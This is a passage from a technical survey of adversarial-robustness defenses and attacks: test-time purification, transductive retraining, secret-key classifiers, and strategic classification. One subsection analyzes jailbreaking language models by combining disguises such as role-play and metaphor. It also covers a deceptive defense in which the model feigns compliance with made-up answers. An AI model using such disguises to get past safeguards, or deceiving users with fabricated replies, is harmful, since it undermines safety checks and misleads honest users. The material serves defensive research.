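The function g may still be better than f, as a vote among classifiers can be better than any of its members. But the defender could have committed to the same g in advance, so the improvement doesn't come from moving last. Sometimes g is no better than f. Alfarra and colleagues proposed a defense that changes each image to make the network more confident in the label it already predicts, then classifies the changed image. Apart from rare rounding errors, the label stays the same, so f and g have the same adversarial risk. The defense only flattens the loss, so a gradient attack has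 little gradient to follow.

Moving last itself helps the defender if the adjustment depends on information the attacker lacks when choosing x′, such as a fresh random draw, the other pictures in the batch or a secret that the defender keeps over time. For an attacker who knows how this information is distributed, the defense is a randomized classifier, so the limits on what randomizing can gain apply to it. Moving last can also help if g takes so much computation that the attacker can't search for its weak points.

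### Nine defenses measured again

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine published defenses against a white-box attacker. These defenses do extra computation on each input. Some alter the picture before it reaches the network, and others alter the network.

No single attack worked best on all nine defenses, so Croce and colleagues adapted their attack to each one. They mostly used APGD, a stronger version of PGD. When a defense had no usable gradient, they used an approximate one, and when a defense was random, they averaged over draws. Against the defense of Alfarra and colleagues they used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted labels.

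The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, except in the second row, where the budget is 2/255. Running time is relative to the same network without the defense.

| What the defense does | First score | Re-measured | Network without the defense | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the features through a differential equation that settles to a stable point | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
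| Corrects the network's internal signals | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Moves the picture to raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Moves the picture to raise confidence in the current label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Moves the picture until two altered copies of it get similar answers | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Moves the picture one step towards what a detector rates as unattacked | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
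| Moves the picture several steps towards what a detector rates as unattacked | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Moves the picture until its features match those of its own altered copies | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Five of the defenses started from an adversarially trained network, and none improved on it. The other four started from networks that an attacker could fool on nearly every picture. Three of these defenses gained about 4 to 6 points. The fourth, the generative model, gained 33.7 points but remained far behind the best adversarially trained networks.

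Part of the overestimate arose because AutoAttack, by default, returns the original picture when it fails to fool a network. Several designers had prepared their attacked pictures on the undefended network and then passed them to the full defense. The first network in the table withstood AutoAttack on more than half of the pictures, so more than half of the pictures passed to the defense were unaltered, and measured accuracy was 60.9 percent. When Croce and colleagues instead passed on the most damaging alteration found for each picture, whether or not it had fooled the undefended network, accuracy dropped to 52.2 percent.

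The second defense's designers had argued that attacking it was infeasible because the gradient of its corrections was too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues treated the corrections as constants when computing the gradient, which cut accuracy from 34.5 to 9.5 percent with the same 20 steps of PGD. APGD lowered it to 5.6 percent.

The defense in the eighth row also compares each picture with a set of other pictures, which the published code took from the batch that the attacker had altered. Croce and colleagues built a version that hid the comparison pictures from the attacker, but it did no better than the plain network, even against attacks prepared on the plain network.

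They still consider the approach promising, and suggest that the extra computation at test time could become an advantage if it forced the attacker to do even more. For now, the defender has to do that computation on ordinary images as well as attacked ones.

### Cleaning pictures with a generative model

Yoon and colleagues designed the defense in the last row of the table. It adds random noise to the picture, removes it in ten steps with a model of what natural pictures look like, and classifies the result. It does this ten times and averages the answers. Here the attacker doesn't know the noise. In their strongest test, the designers computed gradients as if the cleaning left the picture unchanged. Croce and colleagues computed the gradient through every cleaning step and averaged it over 200 draws of noise, which cut the accuracy to less than half the reported figure.

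The attack took ten steps, so it needed at least 2,000 runs of the purifier per picture. That is at least 200 times the ten runs the defender needs to classify one. But a defender who purifies every picture could still use more runs in total if fewer than one picture in 200 comes from an attacker.

In 2022, Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, the defense that Lucas and colleagues tested with fixed noise. Its diffusion model removes the noise step by step. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that one later re-evaluation found the claimed gains from diffusion models too high, and another put accuracy under attack at 45.83 percent. *FlowPure* (2025) also reports that researchers have frequently overestimated these defenses, and attributes this to the long chain of random steps through which an attacker has to trace the gradient. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues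 had listed such chains as a source of vanishing or exploding gradients.

An attacker can ignore some purifiers when computing the gradient, but this shortcut fails for diffusion models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that blurring and JPEG compression barely change clean pictures, while diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes to them. Ignoring the purifier therefore does little harm to the attack on blurring or JPEG compression but gives a poor gradient for diffusion purifiers, so a diffusion purifier's high score under this attack is weak evidence of robustness. The paper also finds that purifiers seldom restore the original picture and more often smooth the attack's effect into a consistent direction.

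Attacks have improved as well. *FlowPure* describes DiffHammer as the strongest adaptive attack on diffusion purifiers as of May 2025. DiffHammer finds the random paths along which the purifier is vulnerable and concentrates on them.

*NADD* (2026) argues that existing purifiers add too little noise to withstand strong attacks, because their designers want unattacked pictures to stay recognisable. *NADD* uses more noise and adds a correction step to preserve the picture. The provable bound for noise defenses involves the same trade-off.

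New purifiers also need to be tested against new attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) criticises the evaluation of one improved defense, which was tested only against the attack that had broken its predecessor.

### Retraining on the whole batch

Some services label inputs in large batches, so a defender could retrain the network on the batch before answering. This is transductive learning, in which the learner sees the unlabelled test inputs during training. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, set out the game as follows:

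1. The defender trains a network on labelled data.
2. The attacker receives a batch of test inputs with their correct labels and alters each one within the budget. The attacker knows the network, the training data and the retraining procedure Γ.
3. The defender receives the altered batch U′ without labels, draws fresh random numbers and runs Γ to get a new network Γ(U′).
4. A referee measures the accuracy of the new network on U′.

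The attacker wants the batch that does the most damage to the network that this very batch will produce:

$$\max_{U'}\ L\big(\Gamma(U'),\,U'\big)$$

The attacker can anticipate the retraining by simulating it. The simplest way is to attack the original network, run Γ on the altered batch, attack the resulting network, and repeat. This often fails, because a batch that fools one network may not fool the next, which has been trained on that batch. The Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) instead looks for a batch that fools all the networks from earlier rounds. At the end, the attacker keeps the batch that did best against the network Γ produced from it.

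Chen and colleagues tried both methods on a defense that trains a new network for each batch, using features that look alike in the training and test pictures. The defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.6 percent under AutoAttack, 54.0 percent under the simple rehearsal and 5.5 percent under GMSA.

Dent was easier to attack. Chen and colleagues looked for changes to the pictures that made the undefended network confident in a wrong answer. Dent lowers the entropy of the network's answer, which only makes a confident wrong answer more confident. The next table gives results for the three networks named earlier, on 1,000 test pictures.

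| Network | Alone | Dent+ under AutoAttack | Dent+ under the strongest attack | Dent+ when the attacker also orders the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 57.3% | 80.1% | 58.4% | 51.8% |
| Wong | 42.4% | 69.7% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Ding | 39.7% | 62.8% | 39.1% | 35.0% |

Over seven networks, dent+ changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +2.4 points, compared with the 20 or more that Wang and colleagues had reported.

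For the last column, the attacker collected up to 256 pictures, sorted them by label and sent them in batches of 128, so each batch contained only about half of the ten classes. Dent+ includes a term that favours answers spread evenly over the classes, which probably explains why sorted batches lowered its accuracy below that of the plain network. The other pictures in a batch help the defender only if the attacker doesn't control them.

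One defense did hold up, in which the defender adversarially trains a new network from scratch, with fresh random numbers, after each batch arrives. The attacker prepared the batch against ten networks trained in the same way. Accuracy was 54.1 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.3 percent for a single adversarially trained network, and 94.3 percent on MNIST, compared with 86.6 percent.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the defender drawing random numbers after the attacker has moved. The defense is in effect a randomized classifier that draws a whole network for each batch, which requires a full training run every time. An attacker who prepared using more than ten networks might do better.

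### Guarantees for a learner that may decline to answer

The defenses so far assume a limit on how far the attacker can move an input. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the attacker submit any input. A classifier fixed in advance fails against this attacker, who can find one error and submit it thousands of times. Their learner therefore sees the whole test set before labeling any of it, and may decline to label some inputs.

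The learner trains a classifier h on n labelled inputs. Then n honest test inputs arrive, and the attacker, who knows these inputs, the correct labelling rule, h and the learner's code, replaces as many of them as it likes. The learner sees the resulting test set without labels and chooses the region S of inputs it will classify.

The algorithm, Rejectron, takes a tolerance ε and starts with S as the whole input space. It searches a family C of classifiers for one that agrees with h on all training inputs but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only disagreements in S. It then removes from S every point where the two classifiers disagree, and repeats until no such classifier is left. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

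The proof that errors are rare assumes that the correct rule f belongs to C. Since h made no errors in training, it agrees with f on all the training inputs. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs in S, the search would have found f, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

Honest inputs are rarely rejected because the algorithm never removes a training input from S, and honest test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

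The guarantee depends on the VC dimension d of the family C, which is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. For straight-line boundaries in the plane, d is 3. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever test set the attacker submits, the share of errors and the share of honest inputs that the learner would decline are each at most

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta$$

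For d = 3, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, this is 3.3 percent.

Rejectron uses no randomness and no secret, so the attacker can work out which region S each test set will lead to. The theorem still holds because it covers every test set. The learner benefits from moving last because its rule uses the whole test set, which makes an error noticeable if it is repeated thousands of times where honest inputs would not cluster. A single error is not noticeable in this way, and the guarantee allows up to about 3,300 errors in this example, so an attacker who needs only one message to get through may still succeed.

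The guaranteed bound also shrinks more slowly than in ordinary learning, in proportion to the square root of d/n instead of d/n itself. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families no learner can do better. If even the best classifier errs on a share η of inputs, no learner can guarantee that both errors and rejections stay below √(η/8), which is 5 percent when η is 2 percent.

In a test on handwritten letters, the attacker took one misread example of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each example, with one pixel slightly changed per copy. An existing system that chooses which inputs to decline without seeing the test set misclassified every copy. A simple version of the new method, which trains one model to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, kept errors low and declined few letters that did not come from the attacker.

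Chen and colleagues tried the same simple version on traffic signs with a larger network. It worked against pictures altered by PGD, but it failed to reject subtler alterations from another attack, which caused many errors. It also rejected every sign in a slightly brightened set, although the classifier labelled 98.9 percent of them correctly. The theorem assumes a family of classifiers with a small VC dimension and an exact search through that family, and neither condition holds for a deep network.

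Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, require the learner to label every input but bring back the budget. The attacker may move each input, including those in the training set, by at most γ. There are two labels, and the learner sees the labelled training set and the unlabelled test set after the attacker has altered both. It then picks any classifier from the family that meets these conditions:

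- Around each training input, it gives the correct label to every point within γ.
- Around each test input, it gives the same label to every point within γ.

The learner never sees the original test inputs, but each lies within γ of its altered version, so the classifier gives both the same label. It therefore makes the same errors on the altered inputs as on the originals, which are drawn from the training distribution.

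A suitable classifier is certain to exist only if some member of the family withstands an attacker with twice the budget. Points within γ of an altered input can be up to 2γ from the original, and the classifier has to label all of them alike. If such a member exists, the error is at most

$$\frac{d\log 2n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

which is below 0.1 percent for the numbers used above. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to d. For classifiers fixed before the test inputs arrive, known methods need a number that grows exponentially with d.

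If no member of the family withstands the doubled budget perfectly, the bound is twice the lowest adversarial risk at 2γ, plus a term that shrinks as n grows. For the two bell curves centred on −2 and +2, the lowest risk is 15.9 percent at a budget of 1. With a budget of 2, the attacker can move both centres to 0, so the lowest risk is 50 percent. Twice that is 100 percent, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

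## Defenses that rest on a secret

A defender can hide a fresh random draw from an attacker, or a secret that stays the same from one input to the next. Cryptographers protect messages with such a secret, and several research groups have tried to protect image classifiers in the same way.

### A coin and a key

A randomized classifier flips a new coin for every query, so an attacker who works out one flip from the answer learns nothing about the next. A key is a random choice that the defender makes once and keeps using. In the two-filter game, a defender who flips the coin once and installs the filter it picks has a key, and the spammer learns it from the first answer.

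Cryptographers design their systems to withstand an opponent who knows everything except the key. This rule is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published it in 1883. It is practical because many people have to know how a system works and rebuilding it after a leak takes a lot of work, while a key is a short string that few people need to see and that is usually easy to replace. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) applies the principle to image classifiers. Its attacker knows the method, the network's design and the training data, and can see the classifier's label for any picture, but does not know the key.

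The white-box attacker of the earlier sections knows everything except fresh random draws. A keyed defense also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the key. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, accept this assumption only if the secret is easy to replace and the attacker cannot extract it from the system.

A secret key allows more accurate training than fresh randomness does. Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*, point out that a network can learn to classify pictures transformed with one particular key. If the transformation is instead drawn at random each time, the network has to handle every possible draw and can only do well on average.

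### What each answer gives away

Suppose the defender picks one of 1,024 models at random and keeps using it, and the attacker has copies of all of them. The attacker can't count on a yes-or-no answer to rule out more than half of the remaining models, so guaranteeing an identification takes at least 10 answers (1,024 is 2¹⁰). Ten are enough if the attacker can always find an input that splits the remaining models evenly. A classifier with ten labels can reveal more per answer. Four answers can form 10,000 different patterns, so four inputs could be enough.

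At the other extreme, the models might agree on everything except that each errs on one input of its own. Each question then rules out only one model, and the attacker needs about 512 questions on average to identify the one in use. More disagreement among the models therefore makes a blind attack harder, but it also lets the attacker identify the model in use with fewer questions.

These counts include the attacker's questions but not the computing work. In principle, 64 well-chosen answers could be enough to single out a 64-bit key, but the attacker would still have to find which of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ keys fits them. At a million keys a second, that could take more than 580,000 years. A long key can therefore stay safe after many answers if the attacker has no shortcut.

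### Scrambled pictures

The 2018 defense of Taran and colleagues uses a secret key to shuffle the pixels of every picture into the same fixed order, both in training and in use, before an ordinary network classifies it. They tested it on 1,000 MNIST digits with attacks that made an undefended network misclassify 92 to 100 percent of them. The keyed network misclassified 9 to 18 percent of the attacked digits. On unaltered digits, its error was 1.4 to 3 percent, compared with 1 percent for the undefended network. The attacker had prepared the altered digits on a network without the shuffle, so the test shows only that these attacks transferred poorly to the keyed network.

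Rearranging a whole picture destroys the local patterns that networks rely on. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it raised the error without an attack from 21 to 47 percent. In 2019, Taran and colleagues therefore used a milder transformation, which flips the signs of some of the picture's frequency components, and added up the outputs of several networks with different keys. With 15 networks, the error was 19 percent without an attack and 21 to 23 percent under three versions of a strong gradient attack. *PPD* (2018) describes another defense that hides a permutation, and compares it to ciphers whose security depends only on the key.

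AprilPyone and Kiya divided each picture into small blocks and used a secret key to scramble every block in the same way. They tried shuffling the values in a block, inverting half of them, or encrypting half of them. With encryption and blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, they reported 92.3 percent accuracy on untouched CIFAR-10 pictures and 91.5 percent under PGD with a budget of 8/255. A network trained by a fast form of adversarial training scored 46.4 percent under the same attack. Their attacker knew the network's weights and the algorithm but had to guess the key. In one test, the attacker averaged the gradient over 30 guesses.

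The results for inverted values show that the number of possible keys is a poor measure of security. A block of 2 by 2 pixels has 12 colour values, and there are only 924 ways to choose which six to invert. An attacker with the weights could try every pattern on a few labelled pictures and keep the one that gives high accuracy. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, the number of patterns has more than 200 digits, but PGD still succeeded on 99 percent of the pictures with a guessed key that was wrong but close enough for the attack to work.

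### Attacking without the key

AprilPyone and Kiya reasoned that an attacker without the key would get no useful information about the model, and *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022) repeated the claim. Later that year, Rusu, Calian and colleagues showed in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* that an attacker who has the weights does not need the key.

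Their attack, Parametric Bypass Approximation (PBA), replaces the secret transformation with a small trainable network h with parameters ψ. It leaves the defended classifier f and its weights θ unchanged and trains only h, on the public training pictures, to make the combination classify correctly:

$$\psi^*=\arg\min_\psi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(h_\psi(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The attacker then runs PGD on the combined network, whose gradients are all available, and sends the altered pictures to the real system. Taran and colleagues considered a substitute of this kind in 2018 but dismissed it because the attacker could not see the scrambled pictures and so could not learn the scrambling from examples. PBA doesn't need the scrambled pictures, because the classifier's weights already fit the key and training h finds a transformation that suits those weights.

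PBA lowered the accuracy of AprilPyone and Kiya's pixel-shuffling defense from 97 percent to 0 at a budget of 8/255. A block of 4 by 4 pixels can be shuffled in about 10⁶¹ ways, so no attacker could have guessed the right one. The key was still secret when the defense failed, so a key can be impossible to extract and still give no protection.

Rusu and colleagues also designed a keyed defense, LINAC. For each picture, it trains a small network to predict the colour at each pixel position, stops the training early, and gives the classifier the activations of a middle layer instead of the picture. A 64-bit key sets the small network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the pixels. They tried 100,000 random keys, about one in every 180 trillion possible keys. The classifier's accuracy was 93 percent with the right key, 30 percent on average with a wrong key, and 57 percent with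 the best wrong key they tried.

The next table gives LINAC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. A picture counts as correct only if LINAC classified it correctly under all four attack programs.

| What the attacker does | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Prepares the attack on an ordinary network | 81.9% |
| Trains ten LINAC networks with other keys and attacks them | 75.6% |
| Trains ten networks on approximate reconstructions of the pictures and attacks them | 51.2% |
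| Attacks a network trained adversarially with a straight-line budget | 39.2% |
| Combines all of these and one more adversarially trained network | 37.0% |
| Uses PBA | 35.3% |

Attacks made with a single adversarially trained network, which anyone could train without the key or the weights, caused most of the drop in LINAC's accuracy. The network that PBA built around LINAC's weights was 95 percent accurate on unmodified pictures and 0 percent accurate under PGD, so the weights were not robust. Any remaining protection came from the attacker's imperfect copy of the transformation. Rusu and colleagues do not claim that LINAC is robust. Transforming one small picture takes as much computation as running a very large classifier on it.

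PBA needs the weights, which AprilPyone and Kiya's attacker has and Taran and colleagues' attacker does not. If the provider hides the weights as well as the key, the attacker can still send pictures and see the answers, which none of these experiments tested. AprilPyone and Kiya assume that the attacker never sees an answer computed with the right key, but one of their proposed uses is a self-driving car that stores the key and applies it to whatever the camera records. Anyone who can show pictures to such a car and observe how it labels them gets answers computed with the right key. For that person the defended classifier is a fixed function from pictures to labels, so an attack like RayS, which needs only labels, can search it without the key. Both papers by Taran and colleagues leave attacks without gradients to future work. Research on keyed defenses has continued, for example in *Efficient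 Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023).

### How often the secret must change

Replacing the key in AprilPyone and Kiya's defense requires retraining the network. Taran and colleagues recommend giving each device, such as a self-driving car, its own key so that a leaked key exposes only that device, but the maker then has to train a network for each one.

It takes less work to train several models in advance and switch between them, which is called a moving-target defense. This is a Stackelberg game in which the provider leads by committing to a probability for each model. If the provider draws a model for every query, the defense is the same as a randomized classifier. If each switch uses resources, the provider has to decide how long to keep the model it has drawn.

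A simple model gives an answer. Suppose a share s of the attacker's messages gets through while the attacker is still working out which model is running, and that this takes q messages. After that, every message gets through. A switch costs the provider as much as c missed messages. If the provider switches after every T of the attacker's messages, and T is at least q, its average loss per message is

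$$\frac{sq+(T-q)+c}{T}\;=\;1-\frac{(1-s)\,q-c}{T}$$

The loss is s + c/T when T is less than q, so switching earlier only increases it. The best time to switch is at T = q, just as the secret is about to fail, provided that c is less than (1 − s)q. If c is larger, switching is not worthwhile. If s = 1/2 and q = 10, the number of questions needed to identify one of 1,024 models, a switch is worthwhile when c is less than 5 missed messages. In the two-filter game, a single message reveals the filter, so the provider should draw again for every message if c is less than half a missed message.

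A provider rarely knows q and can't tell which messages come from the attacker, who may use many accounts. If loading a different model takes few resources, it is safer to draw a new model at random for every query. Attacks that transfer between the models still work, though, and an attacker who fails can try again, as with other defenses that randomize each query.

### Sensors that the intruder can or cannot see

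*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a visible defense with a hidden one in a model of a guarded site. The defender places a limited number of sensors along corridors, and the attacker chooses routes to valuable targets.

In the smallest example, two separate routes lead to two targets, and the defender has one perfect sensor. An undetected intrusion is worth 3 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and a detected one is worth −1 to the attacker and 1 to the defender. If the attacker can see the sensor, it takes the other route, and the defender gets −1. If the defender instead places the sensor by a fair coin flip and the attacker knows only the odds, each route is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 to the attacker, so it uses both. The sensor catches one of the two intrusions, and the defender gets 0. Any odds between one quarter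 and three quarters give the defender the same result, because both routes are still worth attacking.

Hiding the draw also makes the attacker's planning harder. When the sensors are visible, the probability of passing undetected along a route is the product of the probabilities for each corridor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the safest route is a shortest path, which a computer can find quickly. When the draw is hidden, the attacker has to maximize the average of these products over all possible placements, which Lin and colleagues prove is NP-hard.

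That difficulty protected the defender very little in their tests. On networks small enough to check every route, an attacker who considered only the routes that were best against some single placement found the best reply in 54 percent of cases. An attacker who also considered up to eight short paths to each target, measured with averaged corridor weights, found it in 992 of 1,000 cases. Choosing the best odds for the defender is also NP-hard.

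### Attacks that exist but nobody can find

A cryptographic key has to make the attacker's problem hard in nearly every case. NP-hardness doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns a problem's hardest cases, and most of the cases that come up may still be easy. Rusu and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Garg and colleagues (2020) that classifiers could rely on a problem that is hard in nearly every case. Adversarial examples would exist, but finding them would take more computing power than any real attacker has.

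Digital signatures show how this is possible. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but no one knows a practical way to forge one. Suppose every honest input consists of a picture, its label, and a signature covering both. The classifier checks the signature, outputs the attached label if the signature is valid, and otherwise declines to answer. The attacker can change a few pixels and replace the label and signature entirely.

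For any picture and any wrong label, there is a signature that would pass the check. The adversarial risk counts every point within reach, so it is 1, the worst possible value. An attacker with unlimited computing power could find such a signature by trying them all, but a real attacker can't, and can at most make the classifier decline. Seeing the classifier's code and parameters doesn't help, because the classifier holds only the public key. Whoever signs the inputs keeps the secret key, and the classifier's answers don't reveal it.

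This classifier is useless for most tasks, because whoever signs the picture must already know its label. Photographs taken in the street carry no signature. In 2022, Rusu and colleagues wrote that building classifiers with this kind of robustness for problems such as image classification was still an open problem. Email providers use signatures to check which domain sent a message, but a valid signature doesn't show that the message isn't spam.

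### False weak points

A defender can also keep its real weak points secret by showing the attacker false ones. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this idea for language models. In its game, an attacker disguises a harmful request with a combination of techniques, such as role-play and metaphor, so that the model answers it. The defender divides a limited budget c among all pairs of request and disguise. In the simplest version, the amount assigned to a pair equals the probability of catching it and does not affect other pairs.

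The attacker knows these probabilities and uses the least guarded disguise, so the defender has to spread its effort evenly over all N disguises of a request. It does best to spend everything on the most common request. If a share p_max of attacks make that request, the attacker's success rate is

$$1-\frac{c}{N}\,p_{\max}$$

Ten techniques used in pairs give 45 disguises. If three requests make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of attacks and the budget is 2, the attacker succeeds 97.8 percent of the time. Combining three techniques at a time gives 120 disguises and raises the success rate to 99.2 percent.

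Now suppose the defender can convince the attacker that the defense is weakest against one disguise for each request. To do this, Wu and colleagues suggest pretending to accept a malicious request and returning a harmless, uninformative answer that looks like an ordinary mistake by the model. The attacker then uses the disguise that the defender has chosen and guarded. One unit of effort fully covers one request, so a budget of 2 covers the two most common requests, and the attacker succeeds 20 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues prove that the defender never does worse against a misled attacker than against an informed one.

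The proof assumes that the attacker believes the false signal. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the defender should expect the attacker to know the method, and so to suspect that an obvious weak point is bait. The attacker can also test whether the answers are useful, and each test reveals a little more, as with any persistent secret. An attacker who sees through the deception can use any other disguise and always succeed, because the defender has left the others unguarded.

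In the numerical example, the deceptive defense still does better than the honest one if it fools more than about 3 percent of attackers. It catches 80 percent of attacks by those who believe it, while the honest defense catches only 2.2 percent of all attacks. The honest defense is this weak because the model gives the defender such a small budget relative to the number of disguises. The game's payoff also counts only the attacker's success and leaves out honest users, who would get a made-up answer instead of a refusal when a harmless question resembles an attack.

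## Applicants who adapt to a published rule: strategic classification

Lenders, universities and employers also classify people who want a particular result, but they often cannot keep their criteria secret, and the law may forbid it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that the number of books in a child's home strongly predicts success at school. If a school used that number for admissions, parents could buy an attic full of unread books, and the number would no longer predict much. Economists use the name Goodhart's law for this tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once it becomes a target.

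Hardt and colleagues describe a Stackelberg game. The decision-maker publishes a classifier f, and an applicant with features x then pays c(x, z) to present the features z instead. The applicant chooses

$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_z\big[f(z)-c(x,z)\big]$$

The decision-maker wants the answer f(Δ(x)) to match the applicant's true label, which depends on x and does not change when the applicant presents something other than x. The game is not zero-sum, because when a good university admits a good student, both gain.

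### Raising the bar

Suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that applicants with scores of at least 0.5 are qualified. Passing is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score costs 4 per unit. (Hardt and colleagues use the labels −1 and +1, which makes passing worth 2, but much later work uses 1.) An applicant with a score x below the passing bar t will raise it to t if 4(t − x) is less than 1, so everyone above t − 0.25 passes.

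With the bar at 0.5, applicants between 0.25 and 0.5 pay to reach it, and a quarter of all decisions are wrong. With the bar at 0.75, everyone above 0.5 passes and nobody below 0.5 does, so all decisions are correct. But qualified people between 0.5 and 0.75 have to pay to pass. Someone at 0.55 spends 0.80 on a result worth 1.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) defines the cost of strategy as the total that qualified people spend, and the efficiency of a rule as its accuracy minus this cost. In the example, a quarter of applicants spend 0.5 each on average, so the efficiency is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, and no other bar gives a higher efficiency.

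Two changes turn this game into the setting of adversarial examples. First, applicants can move any distance up to ε without penalty but can't move further, so a perturbation budget replaces the cost function. The decision-maker can still do well, because qualified applicants use their moves to pass. For example, if applicants at 0.5 or above are qualified and everyone can move 0.25, a bar at 0.75 still classifies every applicant correctly.

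The other change is to make every applicant want the wrong label. The payoff f(z) then becomes the classifier's loss, and the decision-maker's expected error is the adversarial risk. An attacker with a budget of 0.25 can move the inputs at 0.1 and 0.6 to the same point, 0.35, and do the same for every other pair 0.5 apart. Any classifier gets one of each pair wrong, so the lowest possible error rises from 0 to 1/2. Most of the difficulty in this example comes from the opposed aims rather than the ability to move.

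How hard it is to find the best rule depends on the costs. Hardt and colleagues call a cost separable if it has the form

$$c(x,z)=\max\{0,\ c_2(z)-c_1(x)\}$$

as when a family with 50 books pays for 50 more to look like a family with 100. An applicant then passes whenever c₁(x) is larger than the lowest c₂ among the accepted features, minus the value of passing. Whatever complicated rule the decision-maker publishes, its effect is a cut-off on the single number c₁(x). The decision-maker therefore only has to find the best cut-off, which is why Hardt and colleagues can learn a nearly optimal rule efficiently even when the true labels follow a pattern that no efficient algorithm can learn.

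For general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find even a local optimum, which is a rule that no small change improves.

### Applicants who do not follow the price list

The bar at 0.75 is right only if applicants weigh costs and gains as the decision-maker expects. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue that real applicants often don't. They draw on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and give small probabilities too much weight.

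Suppose applicants feel every cost twice as strongly as the model assumes. They will then move at most an eighth of a unit, so the rule rejects qualified people between 0.5 and 0.625. Lv and colleagues call this over-defense, because the bar is set to counter manipulation that does not happen. If applicants instead dread rejection so much that passing is worth 1.5 to them, unqualified people from 0.375 upwards move far enough to pass, which is under-defense. In both cases an eighth of the decisions are wrong.

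Their remedy is to put the three biases into the applicants' payoff and train the classifier against the resulting behaviour. The decision-maker must then estimate the biases as well as the applicants' cost function, and a wrong estimate of the biases causes the same two errors. Some misjudgment may be tolerable. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with a cost function that was only roughly right and with more or less gaming than the theory predicted. It beat a standard support vector machine even when spammers gamed the classifier only a little.

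Groups can also face different costs, as when only one group can afford test preparation. Suppose most applicants pay 4 per unit and a minority pay 2. The best single bar is still 0.75, because moving it would cause more errors in the majority than it would fix in the minority. Minority applicants can climb 0.5, so unqualified ones between 0.25 and 0.5 get in, and a quarter of the decisions about the minority are wrong. If minority applicants pay 8 per unit instead, the bar excludes the qualified ones between 0.5 and 0.625. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a wide range of costs, the most accurate single bar is less accurate for the minority than for the majority, whether the minority's costs are higher or lower.

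### Lotteries and noisy scores

Braverman and Garg also let the decision-maker publish a probability of acceptance for each score and draw the result after the applicant has moved. In the running example, the probability could be 0 up to a score of 0.375, then rise by 4 per unit until it reaches 1 at 0.625. Raising a score by 0.1 then increases the chance of acceptance by at most 0.4 and costs 0.4, so applicants have no reason to raise their scores.

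The lottery makes mistakes near the cut-off. Someone at 0.45 gets in 30 percent of the time, and overall 6.25 percent of decisions are wrong. But no one spends anything, so the efficiency is 0.9375, compared with 0.875 for the bar at 0.75. Braverman and Garg prove that, if costs meet some simple conditions, some rule of this kind, under which nobody moves, is always as efficient as any other.

A lottery can also be more accurate than any bar when the maximum score is too low for the bar to be raised far enough. Suppose half of the applicants score 1 and half score 2, only those with a 2 are qualified, and turning a 1 into a 2 costs 0.5. If the rule accepts only 2s, everyone presents a 2 and the rule is right half the time. No deterministic rule does better. A rule that accepts every 2 and half of the 1s gives applicants no reason to change their scores, so it is right 75 percent of the time.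 Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' theorem that a deterministic rule does just as well with two labels does not apply here, because changing a score has a cost.

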